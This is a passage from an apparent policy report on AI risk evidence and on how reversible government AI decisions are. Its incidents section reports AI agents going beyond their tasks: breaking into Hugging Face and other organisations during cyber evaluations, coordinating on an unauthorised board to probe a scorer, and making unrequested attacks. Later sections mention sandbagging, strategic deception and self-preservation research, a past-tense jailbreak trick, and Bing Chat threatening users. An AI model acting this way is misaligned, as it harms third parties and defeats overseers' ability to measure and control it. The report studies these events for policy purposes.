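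None of these studies records a biological attack that AI made possible. That is weak evidence of safety, because the reason could be that very few people want to carry out such an attack, that the models don't help enough, or that the safeguards are working. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. If the safeguards prevented harm, a government that dropped them because there had been no attacks would be making a serious mistake.

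### Agents that went beyond their tasks

Tests of dangerous capabilities themselves caused some harm in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

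Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Other laboratories had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A malicious software package from one of these models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*).

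*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AISI gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened its security.

Many of these agents had been instructed to attack something as part of a test, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how an agent would act when booking travel or sorting invoices. Human error also played a large part, at least in Anthropic's cases. But the agents did more than their operators had asked for. AISI also saw this in a controlled setting, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched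 off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The known damage from these incidents is mostly unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which is far from catastrophic. But it all happened during training or testing, when rules on release or deployment would not have applied.

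### What the evidence on loss of control establishes

An agent that leaves its test environment and is then shut down is much less serious than an AI system that people can't stop. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how good the evidence is for the more serious possibility in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that might let a system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication.

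Three of the authors independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They classed a study as speculative if it had a serious failing on any of these criteria. If a study mostly called for caution, they counted it as weak evidence for or against the property, depending on its result.

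They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, which had the most evidence. They rated autonomous replication speculative because the two available studies had conflicting results, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". None of the studies gave strong evidence that its findings would hold in real use. In many of the deception experiments, for instance, the researchers had prompted or strongly steered the model towards the behaviour.

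"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. It would be a misreading to take it as "unlikely" or as confirmation that loss of control is coming. Uuk and colleagues also decline to combine the eight ratings into a single rating for loss of control, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together.

The review is probably too cautious about current systems, since it covers only models available up to mid-2025. Its rating for situational awareness looks especially doubtful because it rests largely on one well-designed study that found evidence against the property. The review's authors acknowledge that more generous scoring would change the rating to "weakly plausible". Bengio and colleagues had already reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

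The ratings are also more persuasive because they are less alarming than one would expect given who produced them and how the studies were chosen. Three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The team also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results.

The 2026 incidents fill part of the gap that the review identified. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions. The laboratories did so by accident, on real networks with real victims. The Hugging Face attack is realistic evidence that agents can coordinate, act for long periods without approval and focus too much on how their work is scored. It is much weaker evidence about self-preservation, and no evidence about whether a system could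 resist a determined effort to shut it down. OpenAI was able to move against its agents once it knew what they were doing.

### AI systems that do AI research

The consequence to look for from automated AI research is faster AI progress. A company whose models speed up its own research could produce new capabilities before governments have dealt with the old ones.

AI companies report that AI is doing more of their own development work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined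 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the end of November Burnham read MPs part of a letter, quoted by LBC, in which AISI said that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence that this is accelerating.

These figures deserve some suspicion because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and both companies benefit from looking as if they are ahead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's system completed successfully. In an independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original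 papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that writing code is easier to automate than judging what the results show.

Even if the figures are accurate, automating a large share of the work can produce only a modest speed-up. Suppose the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before. Research would then take 74 per cent of its former time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If the automated share were 80 per cent, research would be five times as fast, and at 95 per cent it would be twenty times as fast. Because automating the last human tasks adds the most speed, progress could look unremarkable for years and then speed up sharply. Some of the gain would come sooner if people moved to the remaining tasks as AI took over the others.

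Such a loop sustains itself only while the speed-up from each generation of models exceeds the growth in the difficulty of research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new generation takes 12 months to develop, and that each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation needs 1.3 times as much research as the last, the next takes 10.4 months and the one after that takes 9, so progress accelerates. If each generation instead needs 1.8 times as much research, the next takes 14.4 months and the one after that takes 17.3, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of the work. The companies' figures provide evidence about the speed-up but almost none about the difficulty. Research also needs chips and electricity, which better models can't produce quickly.

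The aggregate record shows no such acceleration so far. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra's score was roughly in line with that trend. Growth did speed up in 2024, but long before Claude led any measurable share of Anthropic's research. This is mild evidence against a strong loop today, but it is a poor guide to 2027, because most of the reported automation happened between February and August 2026, and models that fully benefited from it may not have been finished by September.

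### The evidence by domain

The ratings in the last column are judgements of how well the evidence supports each claim, not of how large the danger is.

| Domain | Capability trend | Observed harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Task length doubled every 4.7 months by AISI's February 2026 estimate; later models beat that trend | More AI-assisted attacks since September 2026; more than 48 hours of disruption at a government department | Strong for skill in simulations, moderate for the rise in attacks, weak for how much damage AI added |
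| Biology | Models far above PhD holders on written questions | No attack in the studies described here | Moderate against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices; weak for current models |
| Agents exceeding their tasks | Unrequested attacks in one simulation in 6.3% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% with GPT-6 Astra | Break-ins at Hugging Face and at least three other organisations | Strong that it happens in tests; weak on how often it would happen in ordinary use |
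| Lasting loss of control | Signs of several relevant properties in models up to mid-2025 | None; the 2026 failures of containment were temporary | Weak in both directions |
| AI research by AI | Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months | No visible acceleration in Epoch AI's index by September 2026 | Weak to moderate; mostly the companies' own measurements |

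## The decisions governments face and which of them can be undone

The gaps in the evidence would matter less if governments could correct every mistake later. They can undo some decisions within weeks and others hardly at all. Most of their decisions about AI fall into seven kinds, each with a recent example:

- Who may use a powerful model, and when a company may release it. In June 2026 OpenAI complied with a US government request to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of partners, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).
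- Limits on training and on automated AI research. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a plan by Representative Lori Trahan to add audits of recursive self-improvement to a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.
- Exports of AI chips, and protection of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.
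- The state's own use of AI, including military use. In March 2026 the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).
- Liability, standards, and which level of government may regulate. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).
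- Emergency intervention. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
- International agreements. The call for a shared evidence base at Bletchley Park in 2023 is a modest example.

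### Rating the decisions

Reversibility is how fully a government can restore the earlier situation, and how easily compared with making the original decision. Lead time runs from the start of work on a decision until the decision changes what anyone does. The number of people affected includes people who have never used AI. The loss from a year's delay is the harm a country suffers or the benefits it misses by making the same decision a year later.

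The ratings below are rough judgements, and a specialist could reasonably move many of them by a step.

| Decision | Reversibility | Lead time | People affected | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | High | Days to weeks | The model's users, often millions | High |
| Publication of open weights | None after publication; a refusal is easy to lift | Days to allow, months to restrict | Potentially everyone | High for very dangerous or very useful models, otherwise low |
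| Limits on training and automated research | High for the limit, none for discoveries already made | A year or more | A few companies directly, everyone indirectly | Low if progress is steady, very high if it is accelerating |
| Chip exports | High before shipment, low after | Weeks to months | Developers abroad and everyone their models reach | Moderate to high |
| Protection of weights | High for the rules, none after a theft | Months to years | A few companies; potentially everyone after a theft | High |
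| The state's own use | High for a contract, low for lost expertise or a military mistake | Months to years | From one agency's clients to a whole population | Moderate |
| Liability and standards | Moderate, and lower as firms build around them | Years | Most developers and users | Moderate |
| Which level of government may regulate | Low to moderate | A year or more | The whole country | Low while states can still act |
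| Emergency intervention | High for the order, partial for its effects | Hours to days if the power exists | The model's users | Very high |
| International agreements | Moderate; leaving is easier than rejoining | Years | Several countries | High, because the lead time is already long |

Several decisions, such as whether to allow chip exports, get two ratings for reversibility because permission and refusal have different lasting effects. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. An official can withdraw an approval by letter before a chip ships, but a chip that has shipped will keep working for years regardless of later US decisions.

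Refusing exports can have lasting effects too. A Chinese company that can't buy American chips has more reason to invest in Chinese ones, and it may not go back to buying American chips when the ban ends.

The emergency order of June was easy to reverse, but some of its effects were not. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, but customers couldn't recover the weeks of lost access, and critics argued that the shutdown had given Chinese open-source developers valuable time, according to NDTV Profit.

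Governments can reverse some decisions about their own use of AI when contracts end, and courts can pause others. A federal judge, for example, paused the defence secretary's label on Anthropic with a preliminary injunction. Other decisions are harder to undo. A benefits office that dismissed its caseworkers when it bought an AI system would have to hire and train new ones before it could give the system up. In military use, a mistaken strike can't be undone, even if a court suspends the policy that allowed it.

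### Staged access and open weights

A company that hosts a model keeps it on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, refuse requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model altogether. It can also widen access in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, to give them time to strengthen their defences. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department started with a list of trusted partners when it eased its June order on the successor model, Mythos 5. The public then regained access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with additional safeguards.

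Publishing a model's weights ends most of this control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model unseen by its developer and can alter it to remove its safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a newly released model helps fraudsters steal $10 million a month and that its developer finds out after two months. If the developer hosts the model, it can withdraw the model then, and the total loss is $20 million. If the weights are public, the fraud continues until defences can stop it, and if that takes two years from release, the loss is $240 million. The difference depends on how quickly the developer detects the fraud, since a hosted model whose misuse went unnoticed for two years would also lead to a $240 million loss.

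The same permanence protects honest users. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a dispute between the company and the government, but nobody could have switched off a model those customers had already downloaded. Open weights also helped defenders in July, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

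More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a July letter not to prohibit open weights. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and rejects the idea that open models are inherently dangerous. Its view seems right for most models, which can't do much damage whoever uses them. But an open model that could do a lot of damage differs in an important way from a closed one with the same abilities, because its weights can't be recalled after release.

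Foreign developers can also undercut one government's refusal to allow open-weight releases by releasing their own models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 outperforms some leading closed models in some categories. Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance them. China has also proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads them as a sign that Beijing could stop the outflow of models, although it isn't doing so now. If it did, foreign users would keep the models they already have and lose access only to later ones.

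A middle course is for companies to host a model first and publish its weights later. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading American companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation would come before publication, which cannot be undone, and a period of hosting would reveal some kinds of misuse that a test might miss. The Manhattan Institute thinks the range of models that are both safe enough to publish and good enough to beat Chinese ones may be narrow. A compulsory check might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where it is unclear whether weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

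### A reporting duty and a ban on state rules

Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, would have required large AI developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It covered companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed after the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed".

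If Utah had passed the bill and the reports had turned out to be useless, a few rich companies would have wasted some staff time, and the legislature could have repealed the requirement at its next session. Inertia might have delayed repeal, but states do change their laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a lighter law based on notices, before any court had ruled on the challenges to the original.

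Federal pre-emption, in which a statute bars states from regulating, is much harder to correct. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which was the core of the Utah bill. If the federal rules proved too weak, Congress would have to pass another law, and each state would then have to legislate again. Nobody could recover the reports that companies would otherwise have filed in the meantime.

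Putting an expiry date on a freeze of state AI laws helps less than it seems to. A bipartisan House proposal reported in June 2026 would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a freeze of that length. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Over three years, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 23-fold at the slower of AISI's two estimated rates and about 200-fold at the faster. Neither trend is certain to last, but states might face a very different problem when the freeze ends.

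Tobacco regulation is a precedent. The first federal rule, in 1966, required cigarette packs to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues report that companies lobbied for this weak warning and fought a South Dakota bill requiring a skull and crossbones, and that weaker federal regulation pre-empted the states' efforts. The companies did not reach their large legal settlement with the states until 1998.

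The argument for a single national rule is still serious. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, points to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. Small firms can least afford to work out how to obey both. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure is therefore poor evidence of the size of the benefit, though conflicting rules surely cost something.

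In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. This is easier to correct, because a state that found the federal rule too weak could add to it at once. But companies would still face many of the differences between state laws that they complain about, and someone would have to decide which of two different laws is more protective.

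### How early choices persist

The history of the internet shows how a decision can become harder to change even when no law protects it. The US Department of Defense built the early network for a small community whose members trusted one another, and its protocols and security arrangements reflected this. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000, or about $184 million in total. The article suggested ways to improve security at a time when few organisations would have had to change anything to adopt them.

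The network then passed from the defence research agency into commercial use. By 2002 a study for the agency listed internet providers, private network operators, copyright holders and content companies among those with a stake in its design. Each had built on the existing arrangements, so a fix that a few engineers could once have agreed on now needed thousands of organisations with different interests to cooperate. Bommasani and colleagues write that the security flaws were by then effectively locked in.

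The cost of this is unclear. Bommasani and colleagues put the annual damage to the United States in the millions of dollars, but then put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Much of that loss would probably have occurred under any design. A more secure network might also have grown more slowly, and Bommasani and colleagues credit the same early choices with making the internet's enormous benefits possible.

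They also note that AI developers can test systems in isolation and have more control over deployment than the internet's designers had. Lock-in is a greater danger for some AI decisions than for others. Companies replace a hosted model within months, so a mistake about one model does not last long. A standard for how AI agents identify themselves to banks and websites would be harder to undo, like an internet protocol, because every bank and website would build software around it. Liability rules are also hard to undo because insurers and companies adjust their policies and contracts to them.

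### When inaction is irreversible

A government that postpones a decision about open weights may not face the same choice later, though governments that delay often assume they will. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights before anyone restricts it, the model can no longer be kept private.

Enforcement can come too late in the same way. Lau and colleagues describe how Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add the company to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. If the accusation is true, any chips that reached China in the meantime are still there. A week earlier, Commerce had acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.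 Ending a rental is much easier than retrieving a chip, but the developers keep any models they trained before the rental ended.

Delaying a useful technology can do harm that is just as permanent. In the earlier example of the AI system that reads scans, if a ministry took an extra year to approve the better version, 990 more people would die on balance, and approving it later could not reverse those deaths.

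When a government doesn't act on a technology, courts still end up governing it, as they did after the Morris worm. If a legislature writes no liability rules for AI, judges will have to apply older law to each case that reaches them, and companies will plan around the results.

### Whether institutions will be fit for the later decisions

Keeping a choice open is useful only if someone will be able to make it well later. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, argues that AI itself could prevent governments from choosing well. He assumes that some years will pass between the widespread use of AI that matches people at most economic work and the arrival of systems far beyond human ability. Governments would have to make their most important decisions about AI in those years, while its effects were disrupting politics.

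Leicht expects three kinds of disruption. AI could displace white-collar workers quickly across many regions and income groups, and their anger could lead to crackdowns or unsustainable spending. Countries without access to the best systems could fall behind, and some might strike before a rival pulled further ahead. Legislatures and civil services might fail to understand a world that was changing faster than they could learn. He therefore thinks it is mostly too early to write detailed policy for superhuman AI, and would work now on labour markets, wider international access to AI, and governments' own expertise.

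His evidence is mostly historical analogy, and he accepts that the argument fails if AI goes from human-level to superhuman very quickly. Disruption could also help by making politicians willing to consider measures they now dismiss, which he partly concedes. He may also have misjudged the timing. He expected AI to become a major political issue only once human-level systems were in wide use, but in an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of American voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice.

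The table suggests two further problems with his advice. International agreements take years, so a government that waits for human-level AI before it starts negotiating might finish too late. He also proposes widening access partly by developing competitive open-source products, which would mean making one of the least reversible decisions early to protect the institutions that make the other decisions. His proposal to build expertise in government has neither problem. Expertise takes years to build, little would be lost if the disruption never came, and it would improve almost every decision in the table.

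### Matching an instrument to a harm

A government that has decided to act still has to choose a tool. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) offers a process for this that starts from AI's possible benefits to society rather than its risks. Officials first set the mandate, the participants and the rules. A wider group, including the AI system's developers, people it affects and independent experts, then discusses whether the system expands or limits what people can do and the opportunities open to them. The group uses the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a starting list of topics, such as health, education and work, and records its arguments without quantifying them. Finally, the decision-makers apply the rules they agreed at the start and publish their reasons along with any dissent.

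Fourie also sorts the available instruments into four types: information, legal authority, money, and the government's own organisations. Each type comes in four strengths, rising from enabling to steering, compulsory, and command. Information instruments, for example, range from published best-practice guides to state-run dashboards of reported risks.

He gives no rule for choosing a policy instrument for a given harm. One way to choose is to ask what is missing. A school that can't afford a security specialist needs money. If companies keep incidents from regulators, mandatory reporting supplies the information. If officials can't judge what the reports mean, the government needs a permanent agency with technical staff.

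Governments can decide how strong a measure to use by considering whether they could repair the harm. If they could, it makes sense to start with the mildest measure that might work and strengthen it if it fails. That approach is dangerous for the publication of a model that could help people make biological weapons, because the first failure might be impossible to undo. A binding check before publication is a stronger measure, but it would be easier to justify in that case.

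Fourie hasn't tested the process on a real decision. Developers' representatives help set the rules and also take part in the final stage, which gives a company several chances to steer the outcome. Fourie admits that the process is also slow, which is tolerable for a liability law that will take years anyway. The process would have been useless for the Commerce Department's 12 June order to Anthropic unless officials had held the discussion long before.

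## Why evidence comes late and how much of it to demand

Governments would find their least reversible decisions much easier if they could wait for proof, but the evidence dilemma often prevents this. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting would leave society exposed. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put the danger of acting early more strongly, writing that it can entrench measures that don't work and that some measures may do harm. An entrenched rule can also take the place of a better one.

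The dilemma is harder for some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Legislators considering a law on sexual deepfakes can hear from victims, whereas those considering one on loss of control must rely mostly on experiments.

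### Harms that appear only in wide use

Some harms are too rare to show up in a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000. A developer who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the problem, and would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance. If 700 million people have one conversation each in the first week after release, about 7,000 of them get dangerous advice. The developer can learn far more from that week than from the test, but only because people were exposed to the harm.

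Other harms depend on how a model behaves with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A separate study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results.

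Some harms take years to appear. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, but researchers can't yet tell whether this is a short adjustment to a new tool or a lasting change. A child who starts doing homework with a chatbot at eight will leave school about ten years later, and by the time anyone has measured the full effect, that chatbot will be long out of use.

A run of good results can also give false comfort. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the disaster of 1986. Even if every launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 39 per cent of the time. We can learn a good deal from the much longer record of everyday AI use. But when an operator gives a new model control of something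 that no model has controlled before, there is no record of that use to learn from.

### What tests miss

Before release, developers can test only a tiny share of what users will do. Bengio and colleagues report that people have got past safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense or writing it in a language that was rare in the training data. Many benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer through shortcuts.

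A benchmark also stops being useful for comparing models once many of them score close to the maximum, and somebody has to write a harder one. AISI's hacking tasks were near that point by the spring of 2026.

A model that can recognise a test causes a different problem. In experiments, researchers have seen models do worse on evaluations than elsewhere, which they call sandbagging. Running more tests that the model can recognise doesn't help, because if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it will behave well on those too.

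Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a model is, because real work is messier than a test, but sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is. Because the errors run in both directions, officials can't correct for bad tests by adjusting every result up or every result down.

### What only the developers know

Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They publish only some of this, often for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure. But the leading companies also have more capable systems in-house than the public can use, so outside researchers may be studying older models. Those researchers can't afford to build their own. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.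 At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Open-weight models ease the problem somewhat, because anyone with the hardware can examine them.

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the behaviour, but Casper and colleagues note that it never published a report on what had gone wrong. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice produces less evidence of danger, so a government that waits for such evidence before acting may never get it.

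### The time it takes to make a law

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also worries that policymakers' recent moves are at least a year behind the technology.

This view comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. The company sells the systems whose importance he describes, and it may find the rules he proposes easier to meet than a smaller rival would. His forecast assumes that more computing power will keep producing more capable models for at least another year or two.

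If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every D months, and a law takes effect T months after work on it begins, systems at that point can complete tasks 2^(T/D) times as long as when the work began. METR's measurements gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and several later estimates give about four.

| Time from start to effect | Task length if it doubles every 7 months | Task length if it doubles every 4 months |
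|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times |
| 30 months | 20 times | 180 times |

Suppose officials start work on a law when AI systems can do one-hour tasks, and the law takes effect 18 months later. By then, the systems can do tasks of about six hours at the slower rate and 23 hours at the faster one. The last row shows what happens if the government waits a year for better evidence before starting the same 18-month process.

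These multiples measure task length, not danger. A system that can do a 23-hour bookkeeping task instead of a one-hour one isn't 23 times as dangerous, and may not be more dangerous at all. The trend could also slow, and the longest tasks here are longer than METR can reliably measure.

How outdated a law becomes depends on what it specifies. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a model could stay below the threshold and still become more capable. A duty to report serious incidents contains no such threshold, although someone still has to define "serious".

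Governments don't always need a new law to act. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Amodei published his essay on 11 June, and the US Commerce Department restricted two of his company's models the next day. It could act that quickly because it used existing export controls. So Amodei seems right about legislation, but that doesn't mean governments as a whole are too slow.

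Amodei also warns against writing rules too early. He says that when Anthropic sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, it is very likely to spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter very little, and to leave out some of the biggest risks. The figure seems to be an impression rather than a measurement, but it comes from a company writing rules for its own products. Such a company has far more information than a legislature and can change its policy much more easily than Congress can change a law.

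For that reason, Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. Amodei now thinks the risks are clearly here, and he wants governments to be able to block models that are dangerous in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. But his main evidence concerns cybersecurity. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy may not be far behind, so by his own account there is clear evidence so far for only some of the risks he wants to regulate.

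### What a test result can support

Officials need to know what claim the evidence is meant to support before they can judge whether there is enough of it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming about the system, what they tested, and whether the two match.

It helps to separate what a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. If a model gets sums right, that is evidence that people can use it as a calculator, but not much evidence about whether it is intelligent.

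The guide's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, of which experts with PhDs answer only 65 per cent correctly. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about other sciences, such as medicine, because GPQA doesn't cover them. Salaudeen and colleagues find that it gives little support to some developers' claim that the model can reason at graduate level in general.

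They assess such claims against five kinds of validity. The last column of the table below applies each one to the hypothetical claim that a chatbot gives safe medical advice because it passed a test.

| Kind of validity | Question | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | The test had no questions about children |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with an accepted standard? | Doctors who review the answers disagree with the scores |
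| Construct | Does the test measure what it is meant to measure? | The chatbot passed by ruling out implausible options |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Real patients leave out symptoms that the test questions included |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the result? | A clinic uses the chatbot for patients whose language it handles badly |

Salaudeen and colleagues worry mostly about companies that exaggerate what their models can do, but the same questions apply to claims about danger and safety. The NCSC was cautious about AISI's Zero Energy results for this kind of reason, since one simulated network can't represent every well-secured company. Similarly, a model's refusal of all 1,000 harmful requests in a test may be little evidence of how it would respond to others, as the past-tense trick shows.

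Such mistakes can affect the law, since the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark results to help classify models by risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if benchmarks don't measure what matters for safety, governments could trust unsafe systems or restrict safe ones. They want developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before any use in a critical field such as healthcare. That would improve the evidence, but governments would still have to decide how much of it they need before acting.

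### The dispute over how much proof to require

During the fight over California's SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policy. The overview published by Stanford RegLab explains that a major law written without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. The proposal also calls for more research, more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harms after release. In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group of researchers added that policy should help produce evidence faster, for instance by protecting independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

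*Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) sets a stricter condition. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks governments should go beyond existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk compared with existing computer systems. In December 2024, he thought the discussion of that risk still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals. Existing law would still apply to AI under his position, and it already prohibits fraud and hacking whatever tools the criminal uses.

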